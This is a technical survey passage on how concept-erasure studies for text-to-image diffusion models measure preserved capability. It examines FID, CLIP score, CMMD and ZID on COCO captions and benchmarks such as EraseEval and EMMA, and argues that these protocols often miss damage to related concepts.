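Compression can even improve FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches that were already JPEG files, and its FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48 when they slightly compressed its output. COCO's photographs are also JPEG files, so an erasure study's choice of file format could shift its FID. The shift should mostly cancel within a study that treats both models' images alike, but it won't cancel between papers that use different formats.

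FID can also barely change when images have visible faults. *TRIG* removed the fine detail from images and found that Inception and CLIP features changed only slightly, so FID, KID and CMMD are all poor at detecting damage to texture. *TRIG* proposes using features from a network trained to tell real textures from synthetic ones. Jia and colleagues instead turn each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096 and compare how often each code, and each pair of neighboring codes, appears in the two sets of images. They applied ten increasing levels of distortion to 1,000 images, including added noise and shuffled blocks, and their score rose at every level. Like Jayasumana and colleagues, they distorted the whole set, so their test doesn't show how the score would respond to damage in a few images.

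### Lost variety and the ZID score

An erased model can also go wrong by drawing much the same picture every time. Chen studied this with guidance, the setting that exaggerates the prompt's influence. Stronger guidance gives cleaner but more uniform images. Chen generated 500 images for each of six ImageNet classes at four strengths, using a diffusion model called DiT-XL/2, and compared them with real photographs of the same class. These are the results for one class:

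| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | ZID's direction reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 0.652 | 0.805 | +41.1 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 0.890 | 0.639 | −50.3 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 0.814 | 0.251 | −100.2 |
| 8 | 38.4 | 0.698 | 0.065 | −148.3 |

Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. FID was best at a guidance of 2, which is a good compromise between quality and variety. But FID was almost the same at 1 and 8, even though the images at 1 were varied but often poor, while recall at 8 was only 6.5%.

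FID can miss small losses of variety. Chen moved the features of 2,500 real photographs 10% closer to their mean, and their FID against another 2,500 photographs improved slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. An edit that made a model's pictures slightly more alike could therefore leave its FID unchanged, at least with a few thousand images.

The last column of the table comes from ZID, the score that Chen proposes to report alongside a test and a direction. ZID pools the two image sets and measures how similar each pair of images is. It does so in three ways, one based on the ranking of each image's nearest neighbors and two on Gaussian kernels, one wide and one narrow. For each, let $a$ be the average similarity over pairs within the reference set, and $b$ the same average for the generated images. ZID computes two quantities, $W$ and $D$. When the two sets are the same size, these are proportional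 to a sum and a difference:

$$W \propto a + b, \qquad D \propto a - b$$

$W$ is high when images resemble their own set more than the other set, and for the kernels it amounts to MMD. $D$ compares how tightly packed the two sets are. A generator that produces repetitive images has a large $b$, so $D$ is negative. FID and MMD have no counterpart to $D$, because swapping the two sets leaves them unchanged.

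This gives six numbers. Chen standardizes each one by the mean and spread it would have if the labels "reference" and "generated" were random, and converts it to a tail probability $r$, which is small when the number is extreme. With the six probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, the score is

$$S = -\log \min_i \frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}$$

with the minimum capped at 1. One extreme number is enough to make $S$ large, and the other five can't cancel it.

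The permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a score this high. Chen shuffles the labels, typically 499 times, and recomputes $S$ each time. To get the p-value, Chen adds one to the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels and divides by 500, so it can't fall below 0.002. The noise images scored 17.2 on ZID, and no shuffle reached that. The held-out photographs scored 0.86, with a p-value of 0.328. Chen treats the noise result as descriptive because the test assumes that nobody fitted the images to the reference.

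Chen did not apply ZID to erased models, and its p-value would probably be of limited use for them. The test rejected equality in nearly every comparison of a generator with real photographs, including some with good generators. Given enough images, it would likely also reject equality for any erasure that changes the model, even if the change did no harm. Studies that use the same seeds for both models would also have to shuffle labels within each pair, because the two sets of images are not independent. The direction reading seems more useful, because it could show whether an edit had made the pictures less varied. Scores are comparable only when they use the same sample size, features and reference.

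### Missing classes and the case for keeping FID

Chen's paper also contains the best result for FID. In one experiment the second image set lacked some classes entirely, which is roughly what happens when an erased model can no longer draw certain things. With 200 images per set, Chen counted how often each score detected the difference:

| Classes removed | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 88% | 85% |
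| 100 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 94% | 82% | 80% |

FID did better than all seven of the other methods in this comparison, which Chen ran on features compressed to 128 dimensions.

FID's sensitivity to missing classes depends on how many are missing. Removing a share $q$ of the images moves the mean by $q/(1-q)$ times the distance between the overall mean and the mean of the removed images. That factor is 0.25 for two classes in ten and about 0.005 for one class in 200. If the removed classes lie equally far from the overall mean, the first term of FID, the squared distance between the means, is about 2,500 times smaller for one class in 200. An erased model that had lost only tigers would be much closer to that case.

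Evidence from other kinds of known damage supports a similar conclusion. Jayasumana and colleagues acknowledge that FID correctly rises when images get blurrier or noisier, as the paper that introduced it had shown. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but conclude that large values indicate training failures quite reliably and that it is dependable for tracking a single training run. They also say that when small changes, such as new settings for the same model, improve FID, the pictures usually do get better. That last judgment rests on the experience of people who had trained more than 10,000 generators, not on an experiment. They trust FID least for comparing models of different designs. Erasure doesn't change a model's design, so FID should be a reasonable way to detect an edit that damages the whole model severely.

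Researchers also need FID to compare a new method with older ones, because so much earlier work reports it. The scores are comparable only if they were computed under the same conditions. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID on Stable Diffusion, and *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly separated synthetic from real ImageNet pictures only above about 2,000. Parmar and colleagues released a standard implementation, clean-fid, to remove differences in resizing. An erasure study can avoid most of these problems by generating new images from the older method's model and scoring them with the same code, instead of copying the FID from the older paper.

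## FID and CLIP score on COCO captions in erasure studies

Most papers that propose an erasure method check preserved capability in roughly the same way. The researchers generate one image with the erased model for each of 1,000 to 30,000 COCO captions. They compute FID between those images and real COCO photographs, average the CLIP score over all the image-caption pairs, and report both in a table next to the base model's scores. When the two models' scores are similar, the paper usually concludes that erasure left the rest of the model intact.

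*FlowErase-RL* (2026) is typical in using 30,000 captions, with the photographs of COCO's 2014 validation set as the reference. Other studies' setups vary considerably. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) lists the metrics of 20 earlier erasure studies. Eight computed FID on COCO, and four computed it against the base model's own output. For the CLIP score, the counts were six and five. Five studies each used a metric that no other study on the list used.

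### What the CLIP score measures

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. Its developers trained both on captioned web images, so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption. Hessel and colleagues proposed the CLIP score in 2021 as a way to grade captions, and erasure studies use it to grade images. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100 and averaged over the evaluation prompts:

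$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_i \cdot v_i}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th image, $v_i$ is the vector of its caption, and $N$ is the number of captions.

CLIP score can in principle run from −100 to 100, but real averages fall in a narrow band. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 25.75 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 COCO captions. The lowest average in that comparison was 14.07, for the erasure method SAeUron, whose images presumably had little to do with their captions. With this version of CLIP, a working model and a broken one are only about 12 points apart.

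One advantage of the CLIP score over FID and KID is that it compares each image with its own caption. If a share $p$ of the captions gets unrelated images, the average falls in proportion to $p$, while KID changes in proportion to $p^2$. On the scale above, unrelated images for 1% of the captions lower the average by only about 0.12. Real damage would usually lower it even less, because a bad picture of a tiger matches its caption better than an unrelated picture does.

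Some kinds of damage hardly affect CLIP score. CLIP compresses the whole caption into one vector, and it was trained only to pick the right caption out of a batch of mostly unrelated ones, for which recognizing the objects is usually enough. It can match a photograph of a dog chasing a cat without encoding which animal is chasing, because the batch is unlikely to contain a caption about a cat chasing a dog. Training therefore did little to make CLIP encode word order, spatial relations or exact counts. A diffusion model that swapped the colors in "a green banana and a brown dog" would probably lose very little CLIP score.

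The choice of CLIP model can also hide errors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, and Li and colleagues score the images with the same CLIP model. If the encoder fails to distinguish two prompts, the generator and the score can make the same mistake, and the score won't reveal it. Fuchi and Takagi deliberately used a different CLIP text encoder for this kind of reason.

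### EraseEval: eleven methods, nearly one score

EraseEval, the benchmark that Fuchi and Takagi published in February 2025, is a good test of the COCO protocol because it runs many methods under the same conditions. They used 11 methods to erase 18 concepts, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targets were six objects, four artists' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos and four celebrities. They left out AdvUnlearn because their version of it needed more than five hours per concept.

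Each erased model gets four scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. For $M_1$, the original and erased models each generate an image from a prompt that names the target, GPT-4o describes both images, and the score is the similarity between the two descriptions. For $M_2$, GPT-4o writes a prompt that suggests the target without naming it, such as a starry night for Van Gogh, and the score is the similarity between the two models' images. Both scores are set to zero for an image if two separate checks find the target in it.

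$M_3$ and $M_4$ are the COCO protocol, with CMMD in place of FID and each score expressed relative to the base model's. After a little algebra they become

$$M_3 = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{CS}_{\text{erased}}}{\mathrm{CS}_{\text{base}}},\,1\right), \qquad M_4 = \min\left(\max\left(2 - \frac{\mathrm{CMMD}_{\text{erased}}}{\mathrm{CMMD}_{\text{base}}},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

where CS is the CLIP score without the factor of 100. The base model had a CLIP score of 0.279 and a CMMD of 0.521. An erased model gets an $M_4$ of zero once its CMMD is at least twice the base model's. These are the averages over the six erased objects:

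| Method | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ (CLIP score) | $M_4$ (CMMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.835 | 0.579 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.579 | 0.495 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| LocoEdit | 0.701 | 0.421 | 0.988 | 0.945 |
| ESD | 0.485 | 0.302 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.501 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| SDD | 0.937 | 0.561 | 0.365 | 0.000 |
| SalUn | 0.517 | 0.315 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| EAP | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
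| SPM | 0.802 | 0.286 | 0.980 | 0.811 |
| MACE | 0.624 | 0.473 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Receler | 0.957 | 0.659 | 0.964 | 0.974 |

Ten of the 11 methods have an $M_3$ of at least 0.964 and an $M_4$ of at least 0.811. SDD is the exception, and it failed in the same way on all 18 concepts. Results for the other three categories are similar to those for objects.

These losses are larger than they look on $M_3$, because a model whose images ignore the captions still scores well above zero. SDD's 0.365 is close to that floor. Receler's 0.964 is what a model would score if about 6% of the captions got images as bad as SDD's and the rest were unharmed. A slight decline in every image could equally produce the same average.

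SDD's $M_1$ of 0.937 is also odd, since it is the second highest in the table although the model had practically stopped following prompts. Descriptions of two quite different pictures apparently still get a similarity of around 0.94, so $M_1$ mostly reflects how often the target disappeared. For instance, UCE's score of 0.194 on "dog" is consistent with one successful erasure in five images, at a similarity of 0.968. Fuchi and Takagi combine the four scores with a geometric mean, which gives SDD an overall score of zero.

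### Little damage, or a test that misses it?

Fuchi and Takagi conclude from $M_3$ and $M_4$, in their overall findings, that erasure has minimal effect on other concepts, except with SDD. But when discussing the objects, they write that such metrics "do not effectively differentiate the performance of different methods". If the metrics can't distinguish a careful edit from a careless one, they can't show that both were harmless, so the first conclusion has little support.

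Other experiments support the second conclusion. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, ESD models with one object class erased got clearly worse at drawing nine others. Golf balls were among the erased classes, and EraseEval's ESD model with golf balls erased scored 0.985 on $M_3$ and a perfect 1 on $M_4$. The two studies may have used different variants of ESD, so this comparison is only suggestive.

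A cleaner test comes from Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, because they measured both things on the same erased models. Their method, DVE, leaves the weights alone and corrects the model's predictions during image generation. They tested it on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator from the company Black Forest Labs. In one experiment they erased three kinds of object at once, repeated this for 12 groups of three, and used a classifier to check whether the model could still draw objects outside the group. They also ran the usual scores on 480 COCO captions:

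| Model | Accuracy on other objects | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88.3% | 30.85 | 115.27 |
| ESD | 67.2% | 30.46 | 115.15 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.3% | 29.66 | 113.11 |
| EraseAnything | 55.6% | 29.32 | 116.51 |
| DVE | 71.7% | 29.33 | 106.94 |

Every method badly damaged the model's ability to generate the other objects, yet FID improved for three of the four. After ESD, accuracy fell by 21 points, while FID barely changed and the CLIP score dropped by 0.39. The CLIP score correctly fell for every method, but it ranked them poorly. DVE and EraseAnything have almost identical CLIP scores, but their accuracies are 16 points apart.

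FID computed on only 480 images is mostly sampling error, so a larger test might have done better. Even so, a paper that reported only the last two columns could have presented all four methods as nearly harmless.

The results support a narrower version of the optimistic conclusion. For ten of the 11 methods in EraseEval, erasing one concept left the model, on average, about as good as before at generating ordinary scenes like those in COCO captions. This matters because many users ask for such scenes. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) similarly notes that its CLIP score on 10,000 COCO captions mainly reflects overall usability, and it adds a separate test for related concepts, such as "camera" when the target is "gun".

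### Why CMMD didn't help

Fuchi and Takagi thought FID unsuitable, partly because Inception learned its features from ImageNet, so they chose CMMD instead. The change did not make the methods easier to tell apart. The nine methods other than SDD and SPM have an $M_4$ between 0.945 and 0.999 on objects. Such a narrow range is expected from the way MMD is calculated when only a small share of the images is damaged.

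SPM's lower score looks more like the result of a fixed difference in how the images were produced than evidence that CMMD detected damage from erasure. SPM scored between 0.78 and 0.83 on all 18 concepts, whether the target was a frog or Angela Merkel. Its adapter responds to how closely a prompt matches the target, so one would expect its side effects to vary with the erased concept. The difference may come from Fuchi and Takagi's own reimplementation of all the methods.

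Capping $M_4$ at 1 also hides information. Forget-Me-Not scores exactly 1 on 17 of the 18 concepts, which means its CMMD on those concepts was at least as good as the base model's. Exact ties are unlikely, so the erased models' images were probably closer to the photographs than the base model's were. Damage can also cause such a shift, but the capped score counts it as perfect preservation. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) avoids this by computing CMMD between the erased and base models' images on 5,000 COCO captions.

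### What the protocol does catch

The COCO protocol reliably detects a model that has collapsed. SDD is one example, and Li and colleagues found others when they compared 15 existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11 on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. On Stable Diffusion 3, the base model had a CLIP score of 25.37, while ConceptPrune, which removes selected weights, scored 15.16. *EraseAnything++* (2026) compares 13 methods on FLUX.1-dev. UCE had an FID of 30.71 and a CLIP score of 24.56, compared with 21.32 and 30.87 for the base model. The other 12 methods had FIDs between 21.67 and 24.26.

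Averaging CLIP scores over target concepts can hide a severe drop on one of them. ESD's average on Stable Diffusion 3 was 21.36, which suggests moderate damage, but the model with nudity erased scored 25.37, the same as the base model, and the one with Van Gogh's style erased scored 14.54. RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 did fine on five targets but fell to 17.59 on the sixth, the tench (a fish). CeFlune, the method Li and colleagues propose, scored above 25 on five targets but 19.58 on parachutes.

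Smaller differences in CLIP score are hard to interpret. SalUn on Stable Diffusion 3 scored 25.82, higher than the base model, and reached 26.27 after erasing garbage trucks. Erasing garbage trucks is unlikely to make a model better at everyday scenes. If the score can rise by 0.9 without a real improvement, a fall of half a point isn't strong evidence of damage.

A score that matches the base model's can also mean that the edit did very little. UCE scored 25.36 on Stable Diffusion 3, almost the same as the base model, but the target was missing from only 35% of the edited model's images, compared with 31% of the unedited model's.

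FID and CLIP score often rank methods in the middle of the table differently. Among the 13 methods in *EraseAnything++*, MACE ranks fifth on CLIP score and eleventh on FID, while ESD-u ranks eleventh on CLIP score and fifth on FID. The rankings can differ because the two scores measure different things, but this also lets a paper emphasize whichever score favors its own method.

### Why numbers from different papers don't compare

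FID depends heavily on the number of images. Zhang and colleagues report that the same unedited FLUX.1-dev has an FID of 115.27 on 480 COCO captions and 21.32 on 10,000. Its CLIP score was nearly the same on both sets, at 30.85 and 30.87, because CLIP score is a simple average and has no bias from sample size.

They argue that the smaller test is good enough, since DVE beats its rival EraseAnything at both sizes. That is true of the ranking between the two methods. The comparison with the base model changes, however:

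| Target | Method | FID, 480 captions (base 115.27) | FID, 10,000 captions (base 21.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | EraseAnything | 117.08 | 21.75 |
| Nudity | DVE | 108.99 | 21.70 |
| Church | EraseAnything | 114.41 | 23.86 |
| Church | DVE | 112.60 | 22.17 |
| Van Gogh | EraseAnything | 117.97 | 23.41 |
| Van Gogh | DVE | 114.10 | 22.39 |

Four of the six erased models look better than the base model at 480 captions, but none does at 10,000. This may be because erasure made the images less varied, which would reduce the sampling error that dominates a small test.

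The CLIP score depends more on the version of CLIP than on the number of captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 25.75 in the tests by Li and colleagues and 27.9 in EraseEval, and the UCE paper reports 31.32 for its own Stable Diffusion base model. This spread of more than five points is far larger than the gap between most erased models and their base models. Dividing by the base model's score, as EraseEval does, only partly corrects for this, because a collapsed model's score also depends on the version of CLIP. SDD collapsed to 0.365 of the base score in EraseEval, while SAeUron collapsed to 0.55 of the base score on the scale that Li and colleagues used.

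With few captions, the CLIP score is noisy but not biased. If the scores of single images have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the standard error of the average is about 0.2 over 200 captions, 0.1 over 1,000 and 0.02 over 30,000. Using the same captions for both models reduces the error in the difference between them.

Fuchi and Takagi justify using 1,000 captions by showing that the standard deviation of the CLIP score stops changing beyond about 50 prompts. But a standard deviation that stays constant as the sample grows is probably the spread between individual images, which doesn't show how precisely the test measures the average score. They also describe 50 prompts as 1.7% of the full set, but 1.7% of 30,000 is about 500.

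Researchers also copy scores from earlier papers. Zhang and colleagues took the 10,000-caption scores for the base model and eight of the nine competing methods from *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and added scores for their own method, DVE. DVE has the best FID in this comparison, at 21.70 against 21.75 for EraseAnything, but a difference of 0.05 would mean little even if one laboratory had produced both scores.

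### FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and the cost of testing

Gao and colleagues point out that many erasure methods don't transfer easily to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Both models are transformers that use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that moves noise towards an image. According to *EraseAnything++*, FLUX lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE and MACE edit. It also relies on the T5 text encoder, whose vectors for single words are a poor guide to meaning. For example, the nearest words to "nude" in T5's vocabulary are "lean", "deer" and "girl". Researchers therefore have to adapt the older methods before comparing them, and a bad score on FLUX may partly reflect a bad adaptation.

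The utility tests have changed much less than the models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) reports FID and CLIP score on 10,000 or 30,000 COCO captions. *SHIFT* (2026) uses 5,000 captions and FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX. The base model's FID was 31.63, compared with 31.88 after ESD and 32.02 after EAP, so FID again barely differs between the methods. Li and colleagues report only the CLIP score, on 200 captions. The number of captions can vary even within one group of researchers. Zhang and Zhong are also co-authors of both FlowErase papers, and the three papers use between 480 and 30,000 captions.

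*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces HiRM, which edits only the CLIP text encoder, one of the two text encoders that FLUX uses. On FLUX.1-dev, HiRM cut nudity by nearly half and left the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions unchanged. The other encoder, T5, still processes every prompt as before, so the unchanged score is unsurprising and can be weak evidence of preserved capability on these models.

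Generation time explains much of the variation in test size. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.45 seconds per image for FLUX.1-dev on consumer graphics cards (Nvidia's RTX 4090). At that speed, one card needs about 44 minutes for 480 images, 15 hours for 10,000 and 45 hours for 30,000. DVE makes extra predictions at every step and takes 16.37 seconds per image. Testing it on 12 separate objects would take one card about 23 days with 10,000 captions per object, or about 26 hours with 480, the number Zhang and colleagues used for objects and styles.

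Computing limits also affect other erasure evaluations. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) tests only FLUX.1-schnell, citing limited computing resources, and computes FID on 5,000 prompts from LAION, a dataset of web images, instead of COCO. EraseEval covers 198 erased models, so 1,000 captions per model already require 198,000 images, and 30,000 per model would require nearly six million. *EraseFlow* (2025) reports each method's training time in minutes, but generating the test images can take much longer than the erasure itself. RECE, for example, needs only seconds to erase a concept from an older Stable Diffusion model.

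## How the choice of prompts and reference images hides damage

Each score in these tests depends on the evaluation prompts, which determine what the erased model has to draw, and the reference images, which determine what counts as a good result. "FID on COCO" is ambiguous because it can mean COCO captions, COCO photographs or both. Some studies use COCO captions but compare the pictures with the base model's own output, while others use their own prompts and compare the pictures with COCO photographs. Prompts hide damage when none of them includes the concept the model has lost, and reference images hide it when they make the loss look small or even like an improvement.

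### What COCO captions leave out

COCO's developers collected its photographs by searching Flickr for pairs drawn from 80 everyday object categories and for various types of scene. Crowd workers then wrote five captions for each photograph. They had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, skip unimportant details and leave out people's names (Chen, Fang and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015).

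COCO's caption writers were told not to name people, which keeps celebrities and artists out of the evaluation prompts. *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* (2019) reports that 0% of COCO sentences contain a named entity (such as a person, place or organization), compared with 95.5% in its own collection of news captions. The rule covered only people, so a few landmarks or brands have probably slipped in. But an evaluation on COCO captions, however many it uses, will practically never test whether a model can still generate Will Smith after Barack Obama is erased, or imitate Monet after Van Gogh is erased.

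Many animals and objects are also rare in COCO captions. *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai et al., 2018) compared the captions with the 600 object classes of Open Images, a larger collection of labeled photographs. Of the about 500 classes that are neither too broad nor too rare to be useful, nearly 400 appear in COCO captions rarely or never. Apart from COCO's own 80 categories, only 39 classes, such as "table" and "tree", had more than 1,000 mentions in the training captions. Tigers, lemons, jellyfish and cellos had fewer.

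These counts allow a rough estimate of how often a neighboring concept turns up in a test. The training set has about 118,000 photographs and so about 590,000 captions, which means that 1,000 mentions is 0.17% of them. *Captioning Images with Diverse Objects* (2016) adds figures for more common and for much rarer things. Eight COCO categories, including bus, pizza and zebra, together account for about 10% of the training pairs. At the other end, 52 rarely mentioned ImageNet objects had a median of 27 mentions in 400,000 captions. Assuming that the validation captions have similar frequencies, a test would contain roughly this many relevant captions:

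| Neighboring concept | Share of captions | In 30,000 captions | In 1,000 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical COCO category | 1.25% | 375 | 12 |
| Tiger | at most 0.17% | at most 51 | at most 2 |
| A rarely mentioned ImageNet object | 0.007% | 2 | usually none |
| A named celebrity or artist | about 0% | about none | about none |

The 200 captions in the tests by Li and colleagues probably don't mention a tiger. Even if 0.17% of captions did, replacing every tiger image with an unrelated one would lower the CLIP score by only about 0.02 and add at most about 0.0001 to CMMD measured against the base model's images. About 700 other ImageNet objects, including toads and bloodhounds, don't occur in COCO.

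This scarcity fits Zhang and colleagues' observation in the DVE paper that FID on a general dataset typically varies little with the concept erased. They mention it to explain why earlier work reported FID for nudity but not for objects or styles. Different targets have different neighbors, so scores on a test that detected damage to neighbors should vary with the target.

COCO captions do cover the neighbors of everyday objects. When "car" is the target, many captions mention buses. But many also mention cars, and a successful erasure should make the model fail on those. Unless the researchers first remove the captions that mention the target, that failure worsens CLIP score and FID and looks like damage.

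The damage a study finds can depend heavily on which related concepts it tests. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) reports CLIP scores for two other landmarks after erasing "Eiffel Tower". With ESD-x, the score for the similarly shaped Tokyo Tower fell from 28.3 to 17.7, while the score for a triumphal arch fell only from 28.6 to 27.4, so a study that tested only the arch would have found almost no harm. The scores come from just ten images per prompt, but a drop of more than ten points is hard to explain by chance.

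### When the retain set also comes from COCO

If an erasure method's retain set (the prompts or concepts it protects) consists of COCO captions, testing on COCO captions measures damage only on the kind of prompt the method was designed to preserve. Taking one set from the training captions and the other from the validation captions removes exact duplicates but doesn't solve the problem, because both describe the same kinds of scene in the same style.

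A test that only uses words on the retain list, or words similar to them, understates the damage from closed-form edits. These edits also shift words whose vectors overlap with the target's. A retain penalty pushes that shift towards zero for the listed words and for words whose vectors are close to combinations of theirs. "Bus" and "table" then hardly shift, but "tiger" can still shift a long way if nothing on the list resembles it.

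The strength of the retain penalty affects COCO scores. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo et al., 2025) erases sexual content with a formula like UCE's, followed by a short round of training. A weight $\eta$ in the formula controls how strongly the edit protects a set of preservation prompts. Raising $\eta$ from 0.002 to 0.02 improved FID on COCO captions from 14.16 to 11.67, but it also raised the success rate of adversarial prompts, which are written to bring the target back, from 0.50% to 2.36%. A developer can therefore get a better COCO score with a heavier penalty, but if the protected prompts resemble the test captions, some of that gain won't carry over to other prompts.

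In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues kept the concepts used to test preservation away from every method in their comparison. If a competing method needed a retain set, they gave it only the generic "anchor" concept, such as "person" for a celebrity. They also tuned their own method on celebrities who don't appear in the test. This makes the comparison cleaner but probably understates how well a method like UCE would do in practice, since anyone using UCE to erase one celebrity could list others to protect.

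### EMMA: similar concepts against random ones

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the choice of prompts changes how an erasure method is judged. The benchmark, presented at CVPR 2026, covers 206 target concepts: 79 everyday objects (COCO's 80 categories without "person"), 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. Wei and colleagues tested Concept Ablation, ESD, UCE and MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Forget-Me-Not on version 2.1.

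For each target, they tested two groups of concepts that should survive. The random group had 15 other objects or celebrities, or 10 concepts in the remaining domains. The similar group had the five concepts that ChatGPT judged closest to the target. For unsafe content they used harmless concepts in both groups, to avoid prompting for other unsafe material. They generated 30 images per prompt and used a classifier suited to each domain to check whether the requested concept appeared. FID compared the generated images with the 40,504 photographs of COCO's validation set. These are the results for objects and art styles, with accuracy in percent:

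| Model | Objects, random | Objects, similar | Objects, FID | Styles, random | Styles, similar | Styles, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 42.85 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 111.10 |
| Concept Ablation | 94.4 | 94.2 | 45.04 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 93.95 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 34.81 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 86.44 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 34.64 | 39.7 | 30.2 | 99.18 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 43.90 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 91.85 |
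| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 43.43 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 103.16 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 75.0 | 80.3 | 46.00 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 105.13 |

The base model draws random objects and objects similar to the erased one equally well, so the similar ones aren't inherently harder. After ESD erased an object, accuracy fell by 7 points on random objects and by 20 on similar ones. With UCE, it fell by only 1 point on random objects but by 8.5 on similar ones. Concept Ablation lost almost no accuracy, but it also erased very little. When the prompt simply named the erased object, the object was missing from only 16.5% of the images.

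The gap between the groups is probably a slight underestimate, because if the 15 random objects come from all 78 that remain, on average about one of them is also among the five similar ones. A random group can miss the damage almost completely. For celebrities, ESD's accuracy on the random group only fell from 78.7% to 78.1%, while its accuracy on the similar group fell from 82.2% to 68.6%.

Models edited with Concept Ablation and MACE drew the remaining celebrities 5 to 11 points more accurately than the unedited model. Erasing one person is unlikely to teach a model to draw others, so these gains may come from differences in sampling code or settings. The supplement to *EMMA* confirms that Concept Ablation ran with more denoising steps than the base model.

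The classifier for objects is also less reliable on edited models. Wei and colleagues labeled 50 images by hand for each of four erased objects and three methods. The overlap between the classifier's labels and theirs was 0.97 for the base model and 0.68 on average for the edited ones. Those images came from prompts for the erased object, so the error on neighboring concepts could be smaller. A weak classifier doesn't easily explain why ESD did so much worse on similar objects than on random ones.

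### Why FID improved when accuracy fell

ESD lost a fifth of its accuracy on similar objects, yet its FID improved from 42.85 to 34.81. For art styles, all four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved FID, and ESD had both the best FID and the lowest accuracy. Concept Ablation had the highest accuracy on random logos (48.1%), followed by UCE (38.3%), MACE (36.9%) and ESD (31.1%). The FID ranking was exactly the reverse, with ESD best at 75.87 and Concept Ablation worst at 112.85. Wei and colleagues nonetheless take the FID results as a sign that most methods maintain image quality.

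One reason is that EMMA's FID pools images from two kinds of prompt. Some prompts ask for concepts that should survive. Others ask for the target, to check whether it is gone. For an object there are 31 prompts of the second kind, because Wei and colleagues test the name, ten compound words such as "cutecat", ten synonyms and ten indirect descriptions. There are only 20 prompts for surviving concepts. With 30 images for each prompt, 61% of the images come from prompts for the target. The mean of the pooled features is then

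$$m = 0.61\,m_{\text{target}} + 0.39\,m_{\text{retained}}$$

where $m_{\text{target}}$ is the mean for images from prompts for the target and $m_{\text{retained}}$ is the mean for the others. A successful erasure changes $m_{\text{target}}$ on purpose. If the substitute pictures happen to look more like COCO photographs than the target did, FID improves, and that gain can outweigh any damage to the retained concepts.

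Much of the ranking may come from what each method draws in place of the target. ESD maps an erased object to an empty prompt, UCE maps it to a broader category such as "animal", and MACE maps it to "sky". MACE kept more accuracy than ESD on both groups of objects, but its FID was 9 points worse, probably because pictures of the sky are further from COCO's everyday scenes than the images ESD draws from an empty prompt.

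COCO photographs are a poor reference for art styles. A good painting in Monet's style is far from a COCO photograph, so a model that stops painting and produces something photographic will move closer to the reference. Fuchi and Takagi saw this kind of failure in their 2024 experiments, where prompts for "a painting" produced photorealistic pictures after ESD erased Monet's style. If something similar happened in EMMA, losing an ability improved the model's FID score.

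Like EMMA, *Mosaic* mixes removal with quality. It computes FID between COCO photographs and the images from which the method has removed the target, to judge how realistic those images are. This is reasonable, but the score depends on what replaces the target and doesn't show whether the model still draws other things. Computing FID separately on the retained prompts, for both the base and the erased model, would avoid mixing quality with removal, though the score would still favor photographic images because the references are photographs.

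EMMA also tests for social bias using ordinary scenes, such as a person walking down a street with an umbrella. Wei and colleagues used a CLIP-based score to check whether images from neutral prompts looked more like those from prompts about men or about women. The base model leaned towards men by 0.005. After ESD, the lean was larger in all five domains, for example 0.014 after erasing objects. They write that ESD also amplified ethnic bias, but their CLIP-based scores don't support this, since ESD's lean towards white people was no greater than the base model's in any domain. The gender result suggests that an edit can change who appears in everyday scenes while FID improves.

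### Which photographs the study compares with

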